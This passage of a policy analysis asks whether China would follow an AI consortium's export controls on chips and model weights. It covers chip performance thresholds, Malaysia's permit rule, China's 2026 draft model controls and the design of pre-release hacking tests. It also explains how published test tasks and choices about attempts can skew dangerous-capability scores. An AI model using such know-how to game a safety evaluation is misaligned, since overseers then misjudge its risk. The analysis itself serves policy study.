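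Under this plan, most states could join if they accepted the whole package, and members that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of their chip supply. O'Keefe did not settle whether membership should be limited to democracies. If China built an independent chip industry, the arrangement would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The plan has no equivalent of the declared adherents of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

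The closest existing group to an AI consortium is Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains that had 24 members in June 2026 (The National, 2026). It coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and energy but does not build AI. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* reports that members get preferred access to advanced chips and chip-making tools, while non-members face tighter export controls. The article also links the group to a US policy of staying 18 months ahead of rivals. A rival that copied the group's rules would still be a country that the policy aims to stay ahead of.

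*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends small coalitions of like-minded countries because the Wassenaar Arrangement takes three years on average to agree on a new or revised control. It also recommends separate talks with China on how each side adds items to its lists, names foreign companies and verifies end users. China would then be negotiating limits on both sides' controls rather than adopting a list that others had written.

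All these plans depend on allies, because no country makes everything needed for advanced AI chips. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot slow China much without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make memory chips and chip-making machines.

### How the American rules measure a chip

The nearest thing to a consortium's control list is entry 3A090 on the US Commerce Department's list, which covers advanced AI chips. It ranks them by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way. TPP excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which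 many of the numbers are zero.

In October 2023 the United States set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay below it. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), about half the threshold. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16), more than three times the threshold. A further test divides TPP by the chip's area and covers some smaller chips.

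In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table applies both thresholds to four chips, using their makers' published speeds.

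| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

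The MI325X is less than 1% below the new limit, and the rule names it as an example, so officials probably chose that limit to fit products they were willing to sell. The MTCR's founders, by contrast, based their thresholds on the weapons they feared.

The January rule changed the guideline for deciding on licence applications but not the control list. A state that had copied entry 3A090 the year before would still have had the right list, but it might have been refusing sales that the US government had begun to consider. The list also omits some American controls. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published threshold. A state that copied only the list would have missed that requirement.

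Under the relaxed policy, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for its data centre in another country, officials still start from a presumption of denial.

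### Denial, onward transfer and domestic use

A chip rule can do three things, and a government can adopt any one of them without the others.

| Function | Example | Could China copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips to a rival | US licences for H200 sales to China | No, because China is the buyer |
| Limiting onward transfer to third countries | Malaysia's permit rule of 2025 | Yes, for chips that leave China |
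| Limiting domestic use | Oversight of a country's largest data centres | Yes, through its own law |

China could follow the consortium's controls by requiring a licence for AI chips leaving the country, whether Chinese or foreign, and refusing the buyers that the consortium refuses. Banning imports of American chips would help China's own chip makers, which is the opposite of what denial is for. China also has no reason to help stop smuggling into its own territory.

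The chip case is very different from the missile case. China could agree to restrain its missile sales without giving up any of its own missiles, but a consortium would be asking China to keep chips away from third countries while its members withheld their best chips from China.

COCOM, the Western embargo of the Cold War, is therefore a closer parallel than the MTCR. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and they did the same to China through a related body, ChinCom. The Soviet Union responded by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, recounts how American analysts found unexpectedly quiet propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987. A Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviets the milling machines to make them.

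The embargo probably slowed the Soviet military. An official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb the technology it acquired, and argues that Chinese companies are much better at this. It also finds that COCOM's list kept growing, which made the embargo harder to enforce and strained relations among the members.

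Russia accepted a shared control list only after the embargo had ended, when it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no target country. The Cold War had also ended by then, so the change in the export-control regime cannot fully explain Russia's acceptance. Still, it is hard to find a state that has adopted the control list of an embargo aimed at itself.

### The American reward for matching controls

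The United States already gives easier access to some countries that match its controls. Russia has vetoed additions to Wassenaar's lists since 2022, so the United States, Britain, France, Canada and others have agreed new controls among themselves. In September 2024 Washington began requiring licences to export the newly controlled items anywhere in the world. It made an exception for countries with equivalent controls, as Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains.

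The exception applies item by item. At the start, an American company could use it to send Canada everything in one entry for specialised electronics, but could send Australia only part of that entry because Australia had not yet adopted matching controls on the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists ten foreign countries that qualified for at least one item on 17 September 2024. Finland and Denmark joined the list that day, three weeks after the first countries. The items included machines for etching chips, quantum computers and the know-how for making the newest kind of transistor.

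When a government writes a particular control into its law, its companies can buy that item from the United States without waiting for a licence, so a government benefits even if it copies only some of the controls. This is a much clearer exchange than anything the MTCR offers its adherents.

The exception would be of little use to a rival. All ten countries on the table are American allies, and the Bureau decides which countries to list. For China, the policy on these items is a presumption of denial. The table did not include AI chips, so even a close ally could not use the exception to buy them.

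The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was an earlier plan to license advanced AI chips worldwide. According to the legal news site JD Supra, one of its exceptions was for companies headquartered in 18 favoured places, which the rule listed by name and which included Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

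Even allies may struggle to match American controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that they often lack equivalents of the US list of restricted foreign companies and the rule that extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Most could still control some chips and chip-making equipment that the regimes' lists leave out. If they do not, they may lack the will or the enforcement capacity.

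### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia is a better test of whether an outsider will follow chip rules, because it is neither a US treaty ally nor a Wassenaar member. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presented the requirement as a way to close gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its control list.

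The ministry used the catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so it did not have to amend the list first. A directive issued the same day described the chips in detail. Some of its codes, such as 3U090 and 4U090, closely resemble the American entries 3A090 and 4A090. This looks like list copying, although from one country's list rather than a regime's.

The directive covered more chips than the announcement. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a note by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, points out that it applies to advanced chips from any country, not only American ones. But its notice requirement was narrower than announced. Read plainly, it requires an exporter to give 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows or suspects that the chips will help a programme for weapons of mass destruction. An intentional breach can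 cost a company up to 20 million ringgit.

The condition about weapons leaves a large gap. If a trader in Malaysia wanted to send 1,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company to train a commercial chatbot, nothing would suggest a weapons programme, so on the firm's reading the trader would not have to notify anyone. Yet this is the kind of diversion that worries US officials. The ministry may apply the rule more strictly, but a catch-all clause written for chemical and nuclear goods is poorly suited to a product whose ordinary commercial use is the concern.

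A year later Malaysia still had not put the chips on its main list. In July 2026 it notified the World Trade Organization of licensing for "unlisted strategic goods" (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

Malaysia's rule did not protect it from new American controls. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. American companies' own purchases in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. The licence requirement covers Singapore even though it had joined an American-led group by signing the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025.

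The new rules came during an investigation into several entities in Malaysia linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and suspected of diverting chips to China. Malaysia told data centres to comply and stop dealing with the blacklisted entities. It had approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)).

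China had a similar difficulty with missile parts, since it did not see which exports MTCR members had refused. A consortium that wanted outsiders to stop diversion would have to share some of what it knew about buyers and shipments. It might share this with Malaysia, but would be much more reluctant to share it with China, where many of the diverted chips are thought to end up.

Malaysia also limited its cooperation to controls on American technology. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on chips that American companies produce in the country, but he refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

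Malaysia had strong reasons to go even that far. It depends on American chips for its data centres, and Google alone has a project there worth $15 billion. China has more chips of its own and much less to gain from American goodwill.

### China's incentives as a chip supplier

Chinese law would allow controls on AI chips. The dual-use regulations of 2024 permit temporary controls on any unlisted item, so the commerce ministry could copy the American threshold without first revising its list. The threshold would cover Huawei's recent products, such as the Ascend 950PR chip. Huawei announced that chip in 2025 with a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000.

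China could probably also enforce such a rule against its own manufacturers. For years it failed to stop small traders from selling missile parts, but advanced AI chips, like complete missiles, are made by only a few companies. China has also shown that it can restrict exports when it wants to. In the two months after it imposed controls on Japan in January 2026, its exports of controlled goods to Japan fell by 43%, with rare earths down 78%, according to CSIS. Traders reselling smuggled Nvidia chips would be harder to control.

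At first China might lose few foreign sales by keeping a promise to restrict chip exports, as long as Chinese companies want more AI chips than Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. That estimate is old and came from a government with an interest in describing its controls as effective.

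For the same reason, an early promise would be weak evidence of how China would behave later. Once Huawei had chips to spare, exports would bring in money and tie foreign data centres to Chinese technology. O'Keefe expects a consortium to compete with Chinese offers of technological aid in poorer countries. To follow the controls, China would also have to refuse chips to some of its partners. The consortium would probably care most about buyers such as Russia and Iran. China's missile promises were weakest where they affected a partner, Pakistan.

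American policy towards Huawei has made cooperation less likely. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. According to CSIS, China then stopped rare earth exports entirely. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs, so the guidance was not the only cause. But China is unlikely to restrict Huawei's exports at the request of governments that are trying to shut it out of foreign markets.

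China has some reasons of its own to limit chip exports. It may not want terrorists or unstable neighbours to have powerful AI, and it may want to keep scarce chips at home. Either motive could produce a rule that resembled the consortium's but barred different buyers. For example, China could adopt the same TPP threshold and use it to block sales to Japan or Taiwan while still selling to Russia.

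A consortium could try to win Chinese restraint by offering benefits in return, as the United States did in the 1990s with satellite launches and sanctions relief. But the most valuable thing it has to offer is advanced chips, which its controls are meant to keep from China.

Even so, the US policy on H200s suggests that a bargain is possible. Washington has decided to allow sales to China of chips somewhat behind the best, in return for a 25% fee. It could also ask for controls on onward transfer. The conditions of sale already affect how Chinese companies use the chips. A buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must give the US government a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A Chinese data centre that accepts these terms is following American rules on use inside China, but only for the chips it buys from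 America, and the Chinese government has made no commitments.

Such sales may make the consortium harder to hold together. *Pax Silica*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes Pablo Chavez of another Washington think tank, who describes American policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." CSIS argues that once the United States has exchanged export controls for economic concessions in trade talks, allies have reason to fear that it will reverse course and leave them bearing the cost. China would have a similar worry about any promise of chips, given its experience with satellite launches.

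Limits on domestic use would be the hardest for China to accept as an outsider. O'Keefe notes that China has shown some openness to preventing a catastrophe from AI competition. It might therefore register its largest data centres or supervise what companies do with them, for its own safety and political control. It is much less likely to cap their size, because a state that is behind would lock in its disadvantage unless the consortium accepted a cap too.

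### Counting chips and data centres

Outsiders could check some of this without China's help, but mostly at large scale. For example, the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

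The American threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 333 B200s. The H200s would fit in 95 standard eight-chip servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts a server, they would draw about one megawatt, which an ordinary office or warehouse site could supply. A government could easily miss a site of that size, though it could hardly hide one of the largest AI data centres, which use hundreds of megawatts and need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

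Operators could also stay below the threshold by spreading chips across several small sites, so the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share work over a network. From outside, an inspector can count buildings but cannot see which of them work together or who their customers are. The customers matter most under this rule because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without any chips crossing a border. The Commerce Department therefore relies on data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

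To detect onward transfers, outsiders could estimate how many chips Chinese factories make, subtract those they can locate in China, and try to work out where the rest went. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium, but they have access to the operators' records. Suppose China made 500,000 chips a year with a TPP of 8,000 each, and outsiders could estimate its output to within 5%. The production estimate alone could be off by 25,000 chips, with a combined TPP of 200 million, or more than 16 times the American threshold. The method might reveal a policy of mass exports but would miss many smaller sales.

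Finding a chip abroad would be stronger evidence. If Huawei servers turned up in a Russian military laboratory, their serial numbers could show when Huawei made them and perhaps who first bought them. China might still say a trader had smuggled them, and without Chinese licensing records outsiders could not tell whether officials had approved the sale.

None of these methods shows what a chip is doing. The independent laboratory tests required for H200 exports confirm a chip's speed before it leaves the United States, but not how it is used afterward. Engineers have proposed building devices into chips that would report or restrict their use. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well these devices would resist a well-resourced adversary, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. China would also have little reason to put a consortium's devices in Huawei's chips.

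Close checking would therefore require China to accept inspections, share production records and allow visits to its data centres. China has accepted inspectors before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention and at some of its nuclear facilities. But the convention places the same obligations on every party, and its inspectors also visit American sites. A consortium that wanted to inspect Chinese data centres would probably have to open its own to inspection.

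## Whether a rival would follow an AI consortium's model controls

China has more reason to follow a consortium's rules on AI models than the consortium's rules on chips. A rule that kept powerful hacking tools away from criminals, for example, would protect Chinese banks and hospitals too. In October 2026 China drafted controls on AI models, one of which uses the same threshold as an earlier American rule. But Chinese companies win users abroad by giving their models away, and a consortium could not safely publish the tests it would rely on most.

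### What a consortium might list

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has set. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. A consortium's rules could include:

- a training-compute threshold, which determines which models the rules cover by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training;
- limits on who may receive a model's weights, or on whether its developer may publish them at all;
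- tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon;
- required safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and protecting its weights from theft.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the European Commission can change. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, even if it publishes the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaching them from August 2026. The Act covers models placed on the European market, so a Chinese company that wants European customers must comply whether or not China copies the rule.

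Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it learned from, times six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold but just below 10²⁶, the figure the United States chose for its rule on weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights as well as chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The rule left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The exception for companies headquartered in favoured countries also applied to weights, according to *BIS Announces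 New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese firm's branch in Tokyo would therefore not have qualified.

The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, according to the newsletter AI Central, and American policy then moved towards promoting exports. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two parallel efforts, one to tighten review of advanced chip exports and the other to spread American systems and security standards. An outsider that had copied the 2025 entry on weights would now be following a rule that the United States had dropped.

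The nearest thing to a shared text on tests and safeguards is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a plan for staying below it. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, so two signatories could make opposite decisions about the same model.

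### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部 2026) immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry took public comments until 15 November.

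The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests, which Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The parameter test covers some models that fall below the compute threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the compute estimate. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the American threshold, but the model still meets China's parameter test. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in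 the top ten.

The draft would ban some exports, including models trained on what China classes as "core data", its most sensitive category, and AI technology for generating and mutating malicious software. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

For most other models, the draft is lenient about how companies reach foreign users. MOFCOM explained that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as exporting technology, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection between programs) would not. Developers that publish a model's weights would get an automatic licence, and technology that is already public would not need one. The first companies to use the interim system had little trouble with it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax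 completed their registrations and could then release models openly and license them abroad.

Chinese officials had considered stricter rules than those in the draft. From June, they discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) adds that the regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The companies may have influenced the draft, since it does little to restrict open releases.

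### Chinese safety commitments

Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories in Seoul. Its signature is the closest thing in AI to a declaration of adherence, although it did not bind the Chinese government. Zhipu had not published a safety plan by the agreed deadline of February 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed separate commitments, drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, to test their models for weaknesses, set up safety teams and protect their systems. These commitments resemble the Seoul text but leave out its most demanding promise, to stop if a model exceeds an intolerable level of risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, came closer to such a promise in July 2025 with a framework that sets "red lines" for abilities such as hacking.

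China's government has its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It warns of criminals using AI to make weapons and of people losing control over AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. A notice from the national standards administration (国家标准委), *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), orders work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

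Moonshot, a Beijing company, took a more concrete step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. It removed hacking-related material from the model's training but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

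The reduction is real but small compared with the model's overall improvement. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the filtering. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

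### Copying or independent adoption

A Chinese rule that resembles a foreign one may be a copy, or both countries may have responded to the same problem. Distinctive details are the best evidence of copying. China's figure of 10²⁶ operations does not follow from any known fact about dangerous models. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order, before the rule on weights, and California put it in a law in 2025. Chinese officials could have chosen the number independently, since it is round, but they also said they had referred to common international practice, in a ministry statement reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

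| Chinese practice | Nearest foreign text | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's 2024 signature | Seoul commitments | Direct adoption, by one company |
| Pledge by 17 companies, 2024 | Seoul commitments | Partial copying |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | US rule of January 2025 | Copied number, different purpose |
| Thresholds for parameters and world ranking | None in the US rule | Independent |
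| Moonshot's filtering | Seoul commitments, loosely | Company decision, motive unclear |

Even where China copied the number, its purpose was different. The American rule was meant to keep the best closed models out of rivals' hands. Rong traces the Chinese draft partly to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta for more than $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. The new catalogue would make it easier to stop such deals early, because it also covers Chinese technology whose owner becomes a foreign company.

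In two cases, China has borrowed the form of American rules for its own ends without bringing its policy closer to Washington's. In October 2025 it extended some rare-earth controls to companies at least half owned by a firm on its restricted lists, which Mayer Brown (2025) found "mirrors" a recent American rule. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces China's controls on goods made abroad to another American rule.

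Moonshot's motives are harder to infer from the dates. It announced the filtering a week after the ministries published their draft, but must have removed the data before or during training. However, Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, says officials were already working on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Moonshot may have been anticipating Chinese regulation, worrying about its reputation abroad or acting on its own concern about misuse.

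### Open weights and distillation

A consortium would probably want to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, and this is the control China is furthest from agreeing to. Its draft uses the American compute threshold to decide which models need a licence, but grants the licence automatically when a developer publishes the weights. China would thus share much of the consortium's control list but follow nearly the opposite guideline on publishing weights.

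An open release is the hardest kind of export to undo. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a criminal's account or add a safeguard overnight, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. But as Moonshot points out, open weights also help defenders, because organisations can use them to check old software that nobody else examines.

Commercial interests also favour open models. Chinese models have gained users abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable, and Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 weights within days of the draft controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so a ban on publishing weights would do them little harm and Chinese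 companies a great deal. The control on aluminium tubing was similarly uneven, because it burdened China's small exporters while the countries that wrote it exported hardly any tubing.

The United States and China also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique.

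Distillation weakens a consortium's controls on model weights, because a rival can train a new model on the original's outputs and reproduce some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. It also weakens compute thresholds, because the new model may need much less training compute than the original and so stay below the threshold with similar abilities. The refusals trained into the original model may not carry over either.

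China has little reason to copy a ban on distillation while its companies are the ones learning from stronger models. Its draft does not treat API access as an export of technology, although distillers usually collect a model's outputs that way. China's position could change if foreign companies began distilling Chinese models on a large scale.

### Testing for hacking ability before a release

Suppose a consortium requires developers to test any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations before publishing its weights. The developer must give the model 200 hacking tasks on a sealed network. In each task, the model must find a hidden flaw in a program and write a working attack. If the model succeeds at more than half the tasks, the developer may not publish the weights until it has reduced this ability and repeated the test.

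China could quickly write all of this into its own law. A Chinese developer would calculate its training compute, run the tasks and send the result to the commerce ministry, which would issue or refuse a licence. If a model failed, its developer would make changes such as Moonshot's filtering.

The result would depend heavily on details that a short rule might omit, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task, how much time it has, and which tools it can use. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If all the tasks were like this, a developer that allowed one attempt would report about 20% and publish the model, while a developer that allowed ten would report about 89% and have to hold the same model back.

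The developer must also decide which version to test. An attacker who downloads the weights can retrain the model on the hacking material that its developer removed, so a test of the filtered version may understate the danger. To address this, before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI trained them for hacking and biology tasks and measured how dangerous they became. A consortium could require the same step, and an outsider could copy it.

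Moonshot's stated aim suggests a moving limit instead of a fixed one such as half the tasks. Moonshot promised only not to advance the frontier, so its limit rises whenever someone else produces a better hacking model. If the best existing model solves 90% of the tasks, a new Chinese model that solves 80% would far exceed the fixed limit but still be consistent with Moonshot's aim. Moonshot could argue that such a release adds little danger when a stronger model exists. That argument is weak if the stronger model is closed and its owner screens the users.

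### Secret tests and threat information

The 200 tasks are harder to copy than the rule. If the consortium published them, developers could train their models on the answers, either deliberately or by accident when collecting data from the internet, and the scores would then measure memorization. Some tasks would also be dangerous to publish because they would contain working attacks on software still in use.

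Publishing the test that determines which AI models are controlled could reveal dangerous information, which is a new problem for control lists. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) can announce that gyroscopes with drift below a certain rate need a licence without teaching anyone to build them. But a test for biological weapons knowledge might have to include the questions a would-be attacker most needs answered, along with the correct answers.

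| Part of the rule | Could China have it from outside? |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold and pass mark | Yes |
| Number of attempts, tools and time allowed | Yes, if the consortium publishes them |
| Sample tasks | Yes |
| The tasks used for the real test | No |
| Results from members' unreleased models | No |
| Intelligence on current attackers and their methods | Only if a member shares it |

In the 1990s, China kept its missile export rules secret from the United States. An AI consortium that kept its tests secret would reverse those roles. China would have to trust that the consortium had not chosen tasks on which Chinese models did badly, because it could not examine the tasks itself.

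The intelligence matters because the right pass mark changes with events. Suppose a member's security service learns that a criminal group is using AI to attack the software that runs hospital networks. The consortium might add similar tasks to its test and ask its developers to delay their releases. A Chinese developer using last year's public version of the test would conclude in good faith that its model had passed, and publish the weights that same week. Licensing officers outside the MTCR are in a similar position when they approve an order without knowing that a member has just refused it.

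A consortium could narrow this gap without revealing everything. It could publish old tasks once the flaws in them no longer exist, so that outsiders could at least match their difficulty. It could also run its secret tasks on a Chinese model and report only the score. China might prefer an exchange in which each side tests models with its own tasks. The international network of AI safety institutes that began work in 2024 has run joint tests, but China is not a member.

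### The argument for alignment

The case for expecting China to follow such a rule has five premises:

- China fears the same kinds of misuse as the consortium.
- The consortium publishes a rule clear enough to copy.
- China can test models and make its companies obey.
- China gains something by following the rule.
- Each side can check the other well enough to keep going.

The argument that a rival would follow the controls is strongest for a narrow rule on models' hacking or weapons abilities, because both sides fear those abilities and the rival would give up little by complying. It is much weaker for a general limit on publishing large models.

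There is good evidence for the premise that China and its rivals share fears about AI. MOFCOM cited the spread of malicious AI to non-state groups as a reason for its draft and also spoke of keeping AI under human control. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

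But fear of a weapon can also make a government want it. The same article reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Still, a government can build a weapon while trying to stop others from getting it, as the nuclear powers have done for decades. China's draft would ban the export of AI malware technology but not its development. This argument supports export controls, but not limits on what China trains at home.

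A published compute threshold is even easier to copy than the nuclear and chemical lists were. But the part of a model rule that actually separates safe models from dangerous ones may be secret, and the public part may not last. The United States abandoned its rule on model weights within months of issuing it.

China could avoid both problems by adopting the duty to test but writing its own tasks. The duty is likely to outlast any particular threshold. But two governments could then enforce the same rule and allow the release of very different models, so the consortium would still want a way to compare the tests.

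**Domestic capacity.** China's long failure to stop sellers of missile parts is evidence against its capacity to enforce model controls, and weights are harder to stop than machine parts because they can leave the country over the internet. But only a few companies can train a leading model, and the government knows all of them. It already requires safety assessments before a company launches a chatbot to the Chinese public, although these mostly cover forbidden content.

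Yuyuan Tantian argues that a country does not need to lead in AI to judge its risks, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The computing does cost far less, but the harder part is designing realistic tasks and drawing out everything a model can do, which takes skilled people. China has many such people, though some work for the companies whose models they would have to judge.

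The weakest premise is that China would be rewarded for following the controls. China's biggest steps towards the supplier regimes came when Washington offered something specific, and a consortium is unlikely to offer the advanced chips that China wants most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing its controls strictly. A Chinese official could not count on a reward offered this year still being available next year.

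China may also prefer to write the rules. Yuyuan Tantian says China is no longer a passive recipient of international rules, and criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coalition of democracies to control the supply of AI. In its draft, China promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Governments that want Chinese models may find this offer more attractive than a consortium's conditions.

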